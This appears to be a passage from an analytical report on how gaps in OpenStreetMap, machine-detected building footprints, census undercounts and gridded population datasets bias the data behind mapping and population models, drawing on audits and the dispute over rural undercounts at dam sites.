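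Chinese cities are almost blank in OpenStreetMap because Chinese law prevents this kind of mapping. China's level of human development is high but not very high, so its many cities probably also pull down the average for the "high" group. The model had no building data from China to learn from, but this hardly affects the result, because a city with almost no mapped buildings has coverage close to zero whatever building area the model predicts.

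The evidence therefore supports the first prediction in its general form, but not if "human factors" means wealth alone. Legislation and aid organisations' choices are human factors, and neither cloud nor terrain would produce a gap that ends at the Chinese border. A prediction that coverage rises steadily with wealth, however, would have been wrong for most of the world's cities.

The gaps are also large and clustered. Herfort and colleagues reported a Gini coefficient of 0.8, using a version that compares mapped with missing building area and therefore reflects real skew. Moran's I, which measures spatial clustering, rose to 0.71 in 2014 because mappers favoured cities near those that already had good maps, then fell to 0.56 by 2023.

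However, clustering increased within most regions. In Europe and Central Asia, Moran's I rose from 0.23 in 2010 to 0.65 in 2023, and in Sub-Saharan Africa it rose from 0.12 in 2014 to 0.32. Coverage was very low in Egyptian and Ethiopian cities and much higher in Tanzanian and Ugandan ones. The gap between continents seems to have narrowed somewhat while the gaps between countries on the same continent became sharper. The Gini coefficient also began to rise again after 2021.

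A more recent comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Access Building Footprints* (2026), uses hand-drawn outlines instead of predictions, but covers only ten cities. Trained annotators drew 201,511 buildings from high-resolution images, and OpenStreetMap had a matching outline for 24,678 of them, or 12 per cent. Five of the cities are Chinese, so this is not a global estimate. The results also vary greatly with the unit of measurement. In the median city, OpenStreetMap had outlines for 6 per cent of individual buildings but covered 45 per cent of the building area, probably because one outline often spans several houses. Herfort and colleagues had good reason to measure area, since datasets differ in whether they split a terrace into separate homes, but the share of individual buildings on the map could be well below their 24 per cent.

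### Gaps within cities

A city's average coverage can hide how unevenly it is mapped. Herfort and colleagues mapped coverage square by square in 4,647 of the larger urban centres. Faisalabad in Pakistan has 2 per cent coverage and is one of 1,692 centres that are blank almost everywhere. Guadalajara in Mexico has 10 per cent, most of it in a few well-mapped spots. Las Vegas has 26 per cent, with some neighbourhoods nearly complete and large areas missing. Abidjan in Ivory Coast has 71 per cent, but whole neighbourhoods are missing. Paris has 95 per cent, with only scattered gaps.

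The order of Las Vegas and Abidjan is another reason not to treat coverage as a proxy for wealth. Coverage can also rise quickly. Almost 80 per cent of Paris's buildings were added to the map between 2010 and 2013, so a city's position may depend on whether anyone has organised the work yet.

Abidjan's map is more likely to mislead a developer than Faisalabad's. Faisalabad's shows 2 per cent of the buildings, too few for anyone to train a detector on, but Abidjan's shows 71 per cent, which may look good enough. Buildings in the neighbourhoods missing from the map would then be unlabelled in the training data.

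### What the detectors learned from

Google, Microsoft and the mapping company Ecopia run detectors over high-resolution satellite images and publish the building footprints they find. They have mapped far more buildings than OpenStreetMap's volunteers. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025), which presents a merged global dataset of the same name, counts 0.45 billion buildings in OpenStreetMap, 1.4 billion in Microsoft's dataset and 1.8 billion in Google's, although Google's covers only the Global South. The merged dataset has 2.75 billion, about six times as many as OpenStreetMap.

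Several of these products nevertheless depend on OpenStreetMap. The GlobalBuildingAtlas team trained its detector on OpenStreetMap outlines from areas it had selected by hand, where the map was nearly complete. This should remove most of the missing labels, but it also means that thinly mapped places supply few training examples, which is another cause of uneven error.

*Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team also used a separate dataset of 42 Chinese cities. It also describes the labels behind two other products. TEMPO, a Microsoft map of building density, was trained on Google's building data and on Overture Maps, which merges OpenStreetMap with other footprints. The European Commission's Global Human Settlement Layer (GHSL) was trained on earlier products, including OpenStreetMap and Microsoft's footprints. Google's detector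 for Africa is less exposed to gaps in existing maps because its training images were labelled by hand.

If detectors simply repeated the gaps in their labels, all of these products except Google's should be poor where OpenStreetMap is poor. Some of the relevant audits compare datasets with each other, but a disagreement shows only that at least one dataset is wrong, not which one. Others can measure error because they compare datasets with buildings that people have outlined by hand.

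### Where the datasets disagree

The broadest comparison for Africa is *Building footprint data for countries in Africa* (Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Southampton. The researchers counted the building footprints in four datasets as they stood in early 2023, across 879 provinces and similar units, and calculated the share of each country's footprints that lay in rural areas.

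| Dataset | Average footprints per province | Rural share in the median country |
|---|---|---|
| Ecopia | 556,615 | 50% |
| Google | 534,676 | 44% |
| Microsoft | 241,978 | 38% |
| OpenStreetMap | 110,616 | 34% |

Ecopia and Google have about five times as many footprints as OpenStreetMap, and a larger share of them are rural. Unless most of the extra footprints are false, the detectors have filled many of the gaps left by volunteers, especially in the countryside. In the cities of Sub-Saharan Africa, OpenStreetMap had about a quarter of the building area that Ecopia or Google had, close to the 30 per cent that Herfort and colleagues estimated by a different method.

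But the machine-made datasets also had large gaps. Microsoft's had no buildings in Kinshasa, one of the largest cities in Africa, although the other three datasets did. In the Ethiopian state of Oromia, Google had 14.8 million footprints, Ecopia 13.2 million and Microsoft 2.2 million. Google's dataset left out much of Chad, Mali and South Sudan, as well as the provinces of Cabo Delgado in Mozambique and North Kivu in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Chamberlain and colleagues noted that such gaps are often in areas of conflict. OpenStreetMap had more buildings than Google in 88 provinces and more than Microsoft in 264.

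Most of these gaps exist because people chose which images to process, not because a model made mistakes. Microsoft left out areas where its images dated from before 2014 and areas where it thought detection was unlikely to succeed, judging broadly by their distance from roads and population centres. According to *GlobalBuildingAtlas*, its data also left out all of China, which is the biggest gap in the volunteers' map too, but no detector had learned to omit it. These gaps support the first prediction but are not evidence about the second, which concerns the errors a model makes when it does process an image. Some gaps may have closed since 2023, as both companies have released further data.

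Chamberlain and colleagues then checked whether the datasets show buildings in the same places. They divided Africa into cells about 100 metres wide and, for each pair of datasets, calculated the intersection over union of the cells that contained buildings. Google and Ecopia were the most similar pair, with a median country score of 0.60. In Southern Africa, the median score among the three machine-made datasets was 0.65 in the countryside and 0.94 in city centres.

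That rise could occur even if detectors work no better in cities. In a city centre nearly every cell contains a building, so two datasets will agree on most cells even if they disagree about individual houses. In the countryside, each isolated farm missing from one dataset creates a cell on which the two disagree.

*Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* (2025) compared settlement maps by Google, Meta and Microsoft in 44 African countries and trained a model to predict where they would agree. Geographic and socio-economic factors considerably affected how much the maps overlapped, but the pattern varied widely between countries. The mismatches are therefore not random, although this alone cannot show which of the three maps is wrong in a given place.

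Similar doubts apply to a comparison covering informal settlements. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compares Google's and Microsoft's building footprints with OpenStreetMap in Accra, Nairobi, Caracas, Berlin and Houston. The datasets matched well in Houston and Berlin, but Accra and Caracas appeared to be under-represented. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes Microsoft's average overlap with OpenStreetMap as ranging from 0.46 in Caracas to 0.84 in Houston.

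Detectors may well fail in crowded, unplanned districts, but low agreement with OpenStreetMap is not enough to show it. OpenStreetMap is itself a weak standard in many poorer cities, and a careless outline there would lower the score of a perfect detector. High agreement can also mislead. Herfort and colleagues point out that some OpenStreetMap buildings may already come from imported datasets, and if a machine-made outline is already in OpenStreetMap, comparing the two can't test its accuracy. Caracas and Houston also differ in many ways besides the number of informal settlements.

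### Error against hand-made labels

*Benchmarking Open-Access Building Footprints* avoids this problem by testing eleven datasets, most of them machine-made, against its own hand-drawn outlines. On average, the datasets understated building area by 14.9 per cent and the number of buildings by 34.0 per cent. These averages imply that the typical footprint is nearly 30 per cent too large, which fits the study's observation that detectors often merge neighbouring houses into one shape. Such a dataset may be good enough for estimating how much of a city is built up, but it is much worse for counting homes.

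Microsoft's dataset contained about 51 per cent of the real buildings in the median city, and about 61 per cent of its footprints matched a real building. Google's dataset, which was tested in two cities, contained 59 per cent of the real buildings, but only 32 per cent of its footprints had a match, partly because it tends to split connected buildings into pieces. The study shows that the footprints contain many errors, but it is less helpful on where those errors occur. Half of the cities are in China, only one (Durban) is in Africa, and the annotators avoided fast-growing outskirts, where informal settlements often form, so that new construction would not distort the comparison.

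Lahrichi and colleagues used a far wider sample, ORBITaL-Net, as their reference. It contains 1.49 million buildings that 30 analysts outlined on satellite images from around the world, and a second analyst and an expert reviewed the work. It covers urban and rural areas but has no images of Europe. The researchers divided the images into cells about 77 metres wide and compared the building area in each cell with the area according to four products.

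Their main score, R², measures how well a product captures the differences between cells. A perfect product scores 1, and one that gave every cell the average value would score 0. The table leaves out GHSL, which did worst overall.

| Places | Overture | GlobalBuildingAtlas | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| South America | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Oceania | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
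| Africa | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Asia | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| High-income countries | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Upper-middle-income | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Lower-middle-income | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Low-income | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

All three products are clearly less accurate in Africa and Asia, and this geographic bias is present even where the totals are right. In Africa, Overture's total building area was within 1 per cent of the truth and GlobalBuildingAtlas's within 2 per cent, so overestimates in some cells must have cancelled underestimates in others. GHSL's total for Africa was more than double the true building area, and its R² was −0.37, worse than assigning the average to every cell.

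### Do the errors follow the volunteers' gaps?

Comparing these scores with OpenStreetMap's coverage is a rough test of the second prediction, and much of the pattern fits. Accuracy is higher in high-income countries than in the rest, where it is nearly level. OpenStreetMap's coverage follows a similar pattern, high in the most developed places and low in all the others. Asia has some of the lowest coverage, and Overture, which takes buildings directly from OpenStreetMap, underestimated building area there by 37 per cent.

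South America's results suggest that thin coverage in OpenStreetMap is not the main cause of error. Coverage was 20 per cent in the cities of Latin America and the Caribbean and 64 per cent in those of North America, yet the products were about equally accurate in South and North America. African cities had better coverage than Latin American ones, but the products scored much lower in Africa. Perhaps South America's buildings look enough like those that detectors have learned elsewhere, or other training data made up for the gap.

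The gap between the best and worst continents also differs by product. It is 0.31 for Overture, 0.22 for GlobalBuildingAtlas and 0.14 for TEMPO. TEMPO was trained partly on Overture, but its shortfall in Asia was 11 per cent, compared with Overture's 37. A detector can therefore find many buildings that are missing from a map it was trained on. Google's data, TEMPO's other source of labels, may partly explain the difference, since they cover parts of Asia where OpenStreetMap has sparse coverage.

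This comparison is imperfect because the coverage figures are for cities, while the accuracy scores include the countryside. R² also depends on how much building area varies within a region, so equal errors can produce different scores. The dates differ too, as half of the reference images are from 2017 or earlier and the TEMPO map is from 2023. TEMPO showed 14 per cent more building area in Africa than the reference images did, and some of that excess may be real buildings that went up in between. When Balogun and colleagues matched the dates of one product to those of the reference images, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06 on average and by as much as 0.35 in one study area.

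The prediction is less accurate when areas are compared by population density. Lahrichi and colleagues found more error in crowded places, even though volunteers have mapped large cities better than small ones. In areas with at least 1,500 people per square kilometre, TEMPO's R² fell from about 0.80 to 0.69 and Overture's from 0.67 to 0.46. Detectors probably struggle to separate buildings that stand close together, in which case some of this error is structural bias.

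Balogun and colleagues, who tested seven products in 135 areas, seem to contradict this. For the four products that divide the land into cells, accuracy rose strongly with building density and was lowest below 20 buildings per square kilometre. The results conflict largely because the two studies measured different things. Balogun and colleagues scored whether a product correctly identified cells containing any buildings at all, which is easy in a city. A useless detector that marked every cell as built-up would get an F1 of 0.95 where nine-tenths of the cells contain buildings and 0.18 where one-tenth do. Lahrichi and colleagues asked how much building area each cell contains, which is harder in a city. Depending on the score, an auditor could therefore report a bias against the countryside or against dense districts from the same dataset.

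### When the reference comes from the same map

The seven-product study also shows how OpenStreetMap can distort a test. Overture scored highest of the three products that outline individual buildings, with a median F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.56 for GlobalBuildingAtlas. Overture had generally done worse than GlobalBuildingAtlas against ORBITaL-Net's independent labels. The ranking probably changed because many of the study's reference buildings came from campaigns by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team. Those buildings are in OpenStreetMap, which Overture includes.

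The outlines also suggest that the datasets share data. Where an Overture building matched a reference building, the median overlap was 0.965, which is probably closer than two people would get by tracing the same roofs separately. Overture scored lower against SpaceNet 7, a set of hand-drawn outlines from another source, even though the matching rules were more lenient. Balogun and colleagues acknowledge that shared data may have inflated the agreement, and add that the reference sets differ in location and in how annotators worked.

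This sort of circularity is especially harmful in a study of geographic bias. Humanitarian mapping campaigns concentrate on poor regions, so a reference dataset built from their work will make any OpenStreetMap-based product look more accurate than it is in those regions, where knowing its error matters most.

Between 71 and 81 per cent of building footprints of 20 to 40 square metres had no match in the reference data. Many of these are presumably false, because detectors break large roofs into fragments. But some could be real sheds or small houses missing from the reference data, which Balogun and colleagues suspected was incomplete in a few areas. They also dropped every outline under 20 square metres to avoid drawing errors. This would exclude the smallest dwellings from the test, and informal settlements may contain many of them.

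### Wealth within a country

None of these results shows whether a dataset serves rich and poor districts of the same country equally well. Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024) tested this in Tanzania and the Philippines in *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*. They focused on disaster relief, where agencies may use building footprints to estimate damage and distribute aid. They audited building data from Google, Microsoft, Overture and OpenStreetMap by relative wealth, population density, building size and the balance of urban and rural land. One of their measures was equality of opportunity, taken from research on fairness in machine learning, which is high when a dataset includes the same share of the real buildings in each group and low when it misses a larger share of one group's buildings.

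Accuracy was lower than expected in both countries, and equality of opportunity was lowest between urban and rural areas. For wealth and population density, OpenStreetMap and Overture did particularly badly in Tanzania. One would expect this shared weakness if Overture inherits gaps from OpenStreetMap, and it is probably the most direct sign in any of the audits of a volunteer map's skew passing into another product. However, Overture merges existing footprints, so the skew was copied rather than learned by a detector.

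The biases took different forms in different datasets and differed between the two countries. An aid agency that had checked a dataset in Tanzania would have to check it again before using it in the Philippines.

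## Census undercounts and population grids

Population figures usually come from a census, since building footprints do not show how many people live inside. Models that estimate population, disease rates or poverty often learn from census counts or from maps made with them. Unlike volunteer mappers, who choose where to work, census-takers try to reach everybody, but they still miss some groups much more often than others. Maps made from census totals add further errors.

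A census also contains surplus records, such as a child counted at both parents' homes or a baby born after census day. The net undercount is the number of people missed minus the number of surplus records.

### Estimating how many people a census missed

A statistical office has no true figure to compare with its census, so it counts again. Soon after the census, interviewers survey a sample of neighbourhoods and match the people they find to census records. If the survey reaches people in the census at the same rate as everybody else, then

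matched / census count = survey count / N

where N is the true population. Rearranged, this gives N = (census count × survey count) / matched.

Suppose the census counted 900 people in an area, the survey counted 800, and 720 people were in both. The survey found 720 of the 900 people in the census, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all residents, the 800 people it counted imply a population of 1,000, so the census undercounted the population by 10 per cent.

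| | In the survey | Not in the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the census | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Not in the census | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this dual-system estimation. The figure of 20 people missing from both lists is an estimate that assumes the two counts are independent, meaning that being in one doesn't change a person's chance of being in the other.

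That assumption is weakest for the people a census is most likely to miss. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025) describes residents who want to stay hidden, move often, distrust the government or face a language barrier. Someone who avoids a census-taker for one of these reasons will probably avoid a survey interviewer too. If 70 people rather than 20 had avoided both, the population would be 1,050 and the true undercount 14 per cent. The estimate would still be 10 per cent, because the figures it is based on (900, 800 and 720) would not change.

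Even when nobody is hiding, the estimate can also be too low because some groups are harder to find than others. Suppose each count finds 95 per cent of 500 homeowners and half of 500 renters. Each count then finds 725 people, about 576 of whom are in both, which gives a population of 912 instead of 1,000. Separate calculations for owners and renters give the correct answer, 500 of each. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert panel's review, the US Census Bureau makes adjustments of this kind for home ownership, race and ethnicity. It also compiles a separate address list for the survey. Neither step helps if some renters are much harder to find than others for reasons the Bureau cannot see.

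Matching errors have the opposite effect. If clerks miss 20 of the 720 matches, the estimated population rises to 1,029 and the estimated undercount to 12.5 per cent.

The Census Bureau has a second method, demographic analysis, which adds births and net immigration and subtracts deaths. It works only for the whole country, because movement between states is too uncertain. For children under five, the estimated 2020 undercount was 2.79 per cent in the survey and 5.4 per cent in the main version of demographic analysis. One would expect a gap in this direction if parents left the same small children out of both the census and the survey.

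### The 2020 census in the United States

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) puts the net error in the national count at −0.24 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The errors for particular groups were much larger. In the table, a minus sign means an undercount, and the omission rates come from the National Academies.

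| Group | Net error | Omitted from the census |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −5.64% | 13.5% |
| Hispanic people | −4.99% | 10.5% |
| Black people | −3.30% | 10.2% |
| Non-Hispanic White people | +1.64% | 3.5% |
| Asian people | +2.62% | 3.5% |
| Whole population | −0.24% | 5.8% |

The census failed to count about 18.8 million people correctly, but duplicates, other mistaken records and imputations offset nearly all of these omissions. The Bureau imputes a record when it believes somebody lives at an address but has no details. Some of the 18.8 million therefore contributed to the total, although the census had no real information about them.

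Census errors that cancel out in a national total can still distort a population map. If a census counts a retired couple at both their summer and winter homes and misses a couple in another state, the national total is right, but one town's count is too high and another's is too low. A model trained on local counts learns from both errors.

These results are good evidence for the first prediction, that coverage follows human factors. Most of the undercounted groups were predictable. The Congressional Research Service lists Black people, Hispanic people, American Indians on reservations, young children and renters among the groups persistently undercounted from 1990 to 2020. Renters had an undercount of 1.48 per cent and homeowners an overcount of 0.43 per cent, a difference that cloud and terrain could hardly explain.

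The size of the skew is less predictable. The Hispanic undercount was 1.54 per cent in 2010 and more than three times that in 2020, so a correction based on one census could be badly wrong for the next.

Census errors vary by place as well as by group. The Census Bureau ranked census tracts, which are small statistical neighbourhoods, by the share of households that returned their forms without a visit. The census missed more people in tracts where this share was lower. According to the National Academies, these low-response tracts include many with mostly Black or Hispanic residents.

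State errors ranged from an undercount of 5.04 per cent in Arkansas to an overcount of 6.79 per cent in Hawaii (U.S. Census Bureau, 2022). Tennessee (4.78), Mississippi (4.11) and Florida (3.48) also had large undercounts, and Delaware (5.45) and Rhode Island (5.05) had large overcounts. In 36 states and the District of Columbia, the error was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The state figures are less reliable than the national ones. The Bureau calculated them with a single national model that included state as one of its variables, and some results are hard to reconcile. Texas and California are both 39 per cent Hispanic, but Texas had a significant undercount and California did not. The survey's interviewers also got no interview at 16.8 per cent of occupied addresses, up from 3.6 per cent in 2010. The Bureau published no estimates for counties or towns, so these results cannot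 show how many people the census missed in a particular neighbourhood.

### Larger gaps elsewhere

A US undercount of 5 per cent is small by international standards. Thomson, Leasure and colleagues (2022), in *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?*, collected estimates for low- and middle-income countries from 10 official follow-up surveys and 13 articles. On average, censuses missed 7 per cent of rural residents, 6 per cent of city residents outside slums and 46 per cent of slum residents. The slum estimates ranged from 5 to 100 per cent. Researchers may be more likely to investigate a slum when they suspect a bad count, so 46 per cent could be too high for a typical slum. Even so, undercounts differ far more between slums and the rest of the city than between rural areas and cities outside slums.

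Census counts can also be poor for whole countries. Paraguay's 2012 census may have missed a quarter of the population. Thomson and colleagues noted that one in ten low- and middle-income countries had not held a census in the previous 15 years. Lázár, Boo and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Small Area Population Estimation*, attribute more recent census delays and cancellations to conflict, political change, natural disasters and COVID-19.

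Some statistical offices now use population estimates that don't depend on a full census. Field workers count everyone in a sample of small areas, typically about three hectares each, and a model uses building footprints and other maps to extend the results to the rest of the country. According to Lázár and colleagues, the statistical offices of Burkina Faso, Mali, Papua New Guinea and South Sudan have adopted such estimates for planning, and Colombia's has used them to fill gaps in its census. Gaps in the building data carry over into these estimates. WorldPop's *New Ways to Count Populations When the Census Falls Short* (2026) lists conflict, displacement, dense vegetation and rapid urban growth among the remaining difficulties.

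### How a population grid spreads people over cells

Census offices usually publish totals for districts, but a model that works with satellite images needs a figure for each small square of land. Population grids provide these figures by spreading each district's total over cells, usually 100 metres or 1 kilometre wide.

The simplest grids divide the total evenly among cells. Others put people only where satellites have detected buildings. The most complex use a model to assign more people to some cells than to others. In this hypothetical district of four cells, the third row shows the total spread in proportion to detected housing, but the detector has missed the hamlet.

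| | Town | Village | Hamlet | Forest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 600 | 250 | 150 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Even spread | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Spread by detected housing | 706 | 294 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The same, after a 10% undercount | 635 | 265 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

In the third row, the total includes the hamlet's 150 residents, but the grid places them in the town and the village. In the last row, 100 people are also missing from the total, so redistributing the population among the cells cannot recover them. Someone who checks only the hamlet's cell finds a shortfall of 100 per cent in both rows.

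WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, has used a random forest for one of its best-known population grids. The group trains the model to predict each district's population density from the district's average night-time brightness, distance to roads and similar measures. It then applies the model to every 100-metre cell and rescales the results so that the cells in each district add up to the census count. Some of the inputs, including the distances to major roads and waterways, come from OpenStreetMap, so gaps in that map can affect population estimates as well as building detectors.

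Population grids also misplace people around cities with good censuses. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) compared GHS-POP, the population grid in the European Commission's GHSL, with local data. It reported that the grid showed too many people in city centres and too few on the outskirts, where its errors were also larger.

### The dispute over rural people

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested population grids against counts that did not come from a census. Authorities move residents before a dam floods a valley, and usually count them because they owe them compensation. The researchers compared these resettlement figures for 307 dam projects in 35 countries with the number of people the grids showed inside each reservoir's outline five to nine years before the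 dam's completion. The outlines were on average 18.8 per cent smaller than the officially reported reservoirs, so the researchers multiplied the grid figures by 1.23 to correct for this.

All five grids showed far fewer people than the authorities had moved.

| Grid | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| WorldPop | 53% |
| GWP | 65% |
| GRUMP | 67% |
| LandScan | 68% |
| GHS-POP | 84% |

These figures don't all refer to the same places. Only GHS-POP goes back to 1975, and WorldPop's result is for 63 areas from 2000 onwards. GHS-POP had the lowest figure in each of the 33 areas that all five grids covered in 2000. Accuracy did not vary significantly with national income, although makers of such grids commonly expect it to.

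Láng-Ritter and colleagues concluded that even the best dataset underestimates rural populations by half, and suggested that rural censuses are less complete than people had assumed. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) have since objected in *Billions uncounted?*, as have Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2026) in *Reply to*. The second group includes producers of some of the grids, among them WorldPop's director, Andrew Tatem.

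Koebe and colleagues calculated that if the claim held for rural people everywhere, 1 to 2.6 billion people would be uncounted. They got this range by applying WorldPop's shortfalls of 32 to 80 per cent to the world's 3.24 billion rural residents in 2010. The upper figure should be even higher, because a count that is 80 per cent too low includes only a fifth of the people, which would put the true rural population at about 16 billion. In Thomson and colleagues' review, the average rural undercount was 7 per cent and the highest was 13, so census omissions of that size could explain only a small part of the shortfall at the dams.

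Koebe and colleagues argued that people often leave long before a dam is finished. Germany's Brombachsee took almost 30 years to build, and the settlements in its path were bought up early, so a population grid from a decade before completion might correctly show nobody there. Early departure probably matters for slow projects, but Láng-Ritter and colleagues had also tried dates 10 to 14 years before completion and considered their results robust.

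Koebe and colleagues also objected to using percentage errors for tiny sites. About 13 people lived on the site of another German reservoir, so a grid that showed 7 would be off by nearly half. This is a good reason to ignore the study's figure for Germany, which is based on three dams and roughly 100 people. But such errors do not explain the main results, because the study's researchers added up the people at all the sites before calculating a percentage, and a site with 13 residents hardly affects that sum.

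Large projects can dominate the results. China has 203 of the 307 sites. Without the Chinese sites, GRUMP's shortfall drops from 67 to 12 per cent, while WorldPop's rises from 53 to 71 per cent. The average over all five grids stays similar, but WorldPop then has a larger shortfall than GRUMP, which undermines the study's advice to prefer WorldPop.

The sites are also unusual because reservoirs cover valley floors, which in hilly country often hold more people than the slopes. A grid that spreads a district's total evenly would show too few people in the valley and too many above it, even if the census had missed nobody. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer warned before publication that the conclusions overreached. The researchers replied that the sites were not a special case, because the residents "simply happened to be living" where somebody later built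 a reservoir, but they added a statement that the sample was not statistically representative.

Uhl and colleagues say the later flooding matters because modellers often use more recent maps of water and buildings to make a grid for a past year. If the valley was already under water when those maps were made, the model treats it as a lake and assigns it no population. The dam sites would then be among the worst places to test a grid.

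One of the study's results fits this explanation. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80 per cent for 2000 to 32 per cent for 2010, which Láng-Ritter and colleagues credited to better censuses and supporting data. But the dams at the sites tested for 2010 were completed between 2015 and 2019, and the inputs that Thomson and colleagues list for WorldPop's model include OpenStreetMap data from 2016. Some of these valleys may still have been dry when people mapped them. The other grids showed no significant improvement, though, so the flooding of valleys before they were mapped is unlikely to be the full explanation.

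Poor detection of villages is another likely cause. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* found that the GHSL settlement map of the time contained only 4 per cent of the buildings in a rural test area, compared with 84 per cent for a newer map. GHS-POP puts people only where its settlement map shows buildings, which may be why it did worst. Koebe and colleagues note that the residents of an undetected village are typically assigned to the nearest larger settlement.

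Uhl and colleagues therefore argue that the study confuses people missing from the data with people placed in the wrong location. They estimate that misplacement caused by reservoirs affects less than 2 per cent of the world's rural population. WorldPop reports that the differences between datasets largely disappear when the comparison extends 5 kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This supports misplacement as the reason the grids disagree, but it does not rule out an undercount, because all the grids start from censuses and would agree on the wider area even if the census had missed some residents.

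The Finnish researchers have since moved closer to their critics' position. In a note dated 24 November 2026, added to Aalto University's *"Significant proportion" of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, they write that people who may not have been mapped in the right place may still have been counted, and that their study does not quantify the effect on the world total.

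Most of the shortfall therefore probably comes from grids putting rural people in the wrong place, and the study gives little support for a large hidden rural population. Misplacement is still a serious problem for many uses. If a flood model shows a riverside hamlet as empty, the evacuation plan will leave it out, even if its residents appear in a town's total. Grids that move villagers into towns also make a country look more urban than it is. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (2025) used other data for the urban share of the population for roughly this reason. The study's tests stop in 2010, and newer grids may be considerably better. One of these is WorldPop's Global2, which covers 2015 to 2030, according to Tatem in *WorldPop*.

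### How the errors reach a model

Census errors do the most direct harm when developers use census counts as training labels, as they do for neural networks that estimate population from satellite images. Suppose the census counted 54 of every 100 slum residents and 94 of every 100 people elsewhere in the city, as in the averages above. A model that can recognise slums and reproduces its labels perfectly will underestimate the population by 46 per cent in slums and 6 per cent elsewhere.

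Thomson and colleagues measured how such errors affect a real modelling method. Since no census gives a true population for every 100-metre cell, they created an artificial population for Khomas, the Namibian region that contains the capital, Windhoek, by placing realistic households on buildings traced from satellite images. They imitated an old census by removing buildings absent from older images, and an undercount by deleting households at random, up to 60 per cent in slums and 10 per cent elsewhere. Then they added up the remaining people by 922 small census areas or by 10 large constituencies. These variations produced 32 censuses. They made a grid from each with WorldPop's random forest and compared it, cell by cell, with the artificial population.

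Even without an undercount, an old census represented some areas much less completely than others. A perfect count in 2001 would have equalled 77 per cent of the 2016 number of households in rural areas, 72 per cent in the better parts of the city and only 38 per cent in the slums. Adding the highest undercount lowers the slum figure to 15 per cent.

The grids had large errors in individual cells, particularly in slums. The age and accuracy of the census both contributed, but the main cause was that the modellers had averaged population density over large areas before training. A constituency that contains a slum, a suburb and open land has a moderate average density. A random forest predicts by averaging values from its training data, so before rescaling it cannot predict a density higher than the highest average in that data. The model therefore spreads the slum's residents over the suburb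 and the open land.

This complicates the third prediction, that more data from thinly covered places reduces the error there. A better census would reduce the undercount, but if the census office still published only large-area totals, much of the error in slum cells would remain. Thomson and colleagues recommend training on counts for smaller areas, such as those from household surveys or slum communities themselves, and adding building footprints to the inputs.

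The choice of model also affects the accuracy of population estimates. Lázár and colleagues describe a test in which researchers drew artificial samples from Colombia's 2018 census and compared three models. A machine-learning model did best when the observations were complete and unbiased. Two Bayesian models, which build in assumptions about how population varies between places, did better when the observations were coarse or biased, and in sparsely populated regions. A developer who picks a model by its score on good data could therefore pick the wrong one for a country with a poor census.

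Population figures used as model inputs are often the denominator of a rate. If 800 children in a district have been vaccinated and the grid shows 1,000 children there, coverage appears to be 80 per cent. If the district really has 1,250 children, coverage is 64 per cent, and a model that identifies places in need of a vaccination campaign may miss the district. Hierink, Boo and colleagues (2022) calculated access to public health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa with six population grids. Láng-Ritter and colleagues cite that work among studies whose results depended heavily on the choice of grid, particularly in sparsely populated regions.

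Population errors may also affect estimates of OpenStreetMap's coverage. Herfort and colleagues used population to predict how much building area a city should have. Where the population figure is too low, the prediction will tend to be too low as well, and the map will look more complete than it is.

Censuses and grids also serve as sampling frames, the lists from which survey organisers choose whom to interview. Organisers commonly give each area a chance of selection proportional to its recorded population. An area that the census undercounted by half then has half the chance it should have, and a settlement missing from the frame has no chance. Household surveys supply the labels for many satellite maps of poverty, so the missing settlement may be absent from those labels too. Organisers who weight their results to census totals can carry the census's errors into the weights.

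Sampling by population can bias a model even when the sampling frame is accurate. Suppose half of a country's equal-sized areas have 10 people per hectare and half have 40. The average density is 25, but the survey selects the dense areas four times as often, so the sample average is 34. Lázár and colleagues cite a study that demonstrated this bias and showed that a model that weights each observation suitably can remove it.

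### When the census is also the ground truth

Thomson and colleagues note that grid producers generally measure accuracy for the census areas that went into the model, because they have no finer counts. Like scoring a building detector against an incomplete map, this test cannot detect omissions in the reference data. In the example where 54 of every 100 slum residents are counted, the model whose slum estimates are 46 per cent too low gets a perfect score.

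This ambiguity arose in Zambia. Lázár and colleagues report that 2019 estimates from a model that did not rely on a full census correlated strongly with the country's 2022 census, but were somewhat higher than the census in certain regions. The difference could mean that the model overestimated, that the census missed people, or that the population changed in the intervening three years.

The dam records were valuable because they came from outside the census, even though the sites were a poor sample of the countryside. Follow-up surveys are another outside check, but the US survey interviewed 114,000 households and still could not support an estimate for any individual county, let alone for a grid cell 100 metres wide, which may contain only a few families.

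## Satellite models of wealth and land use

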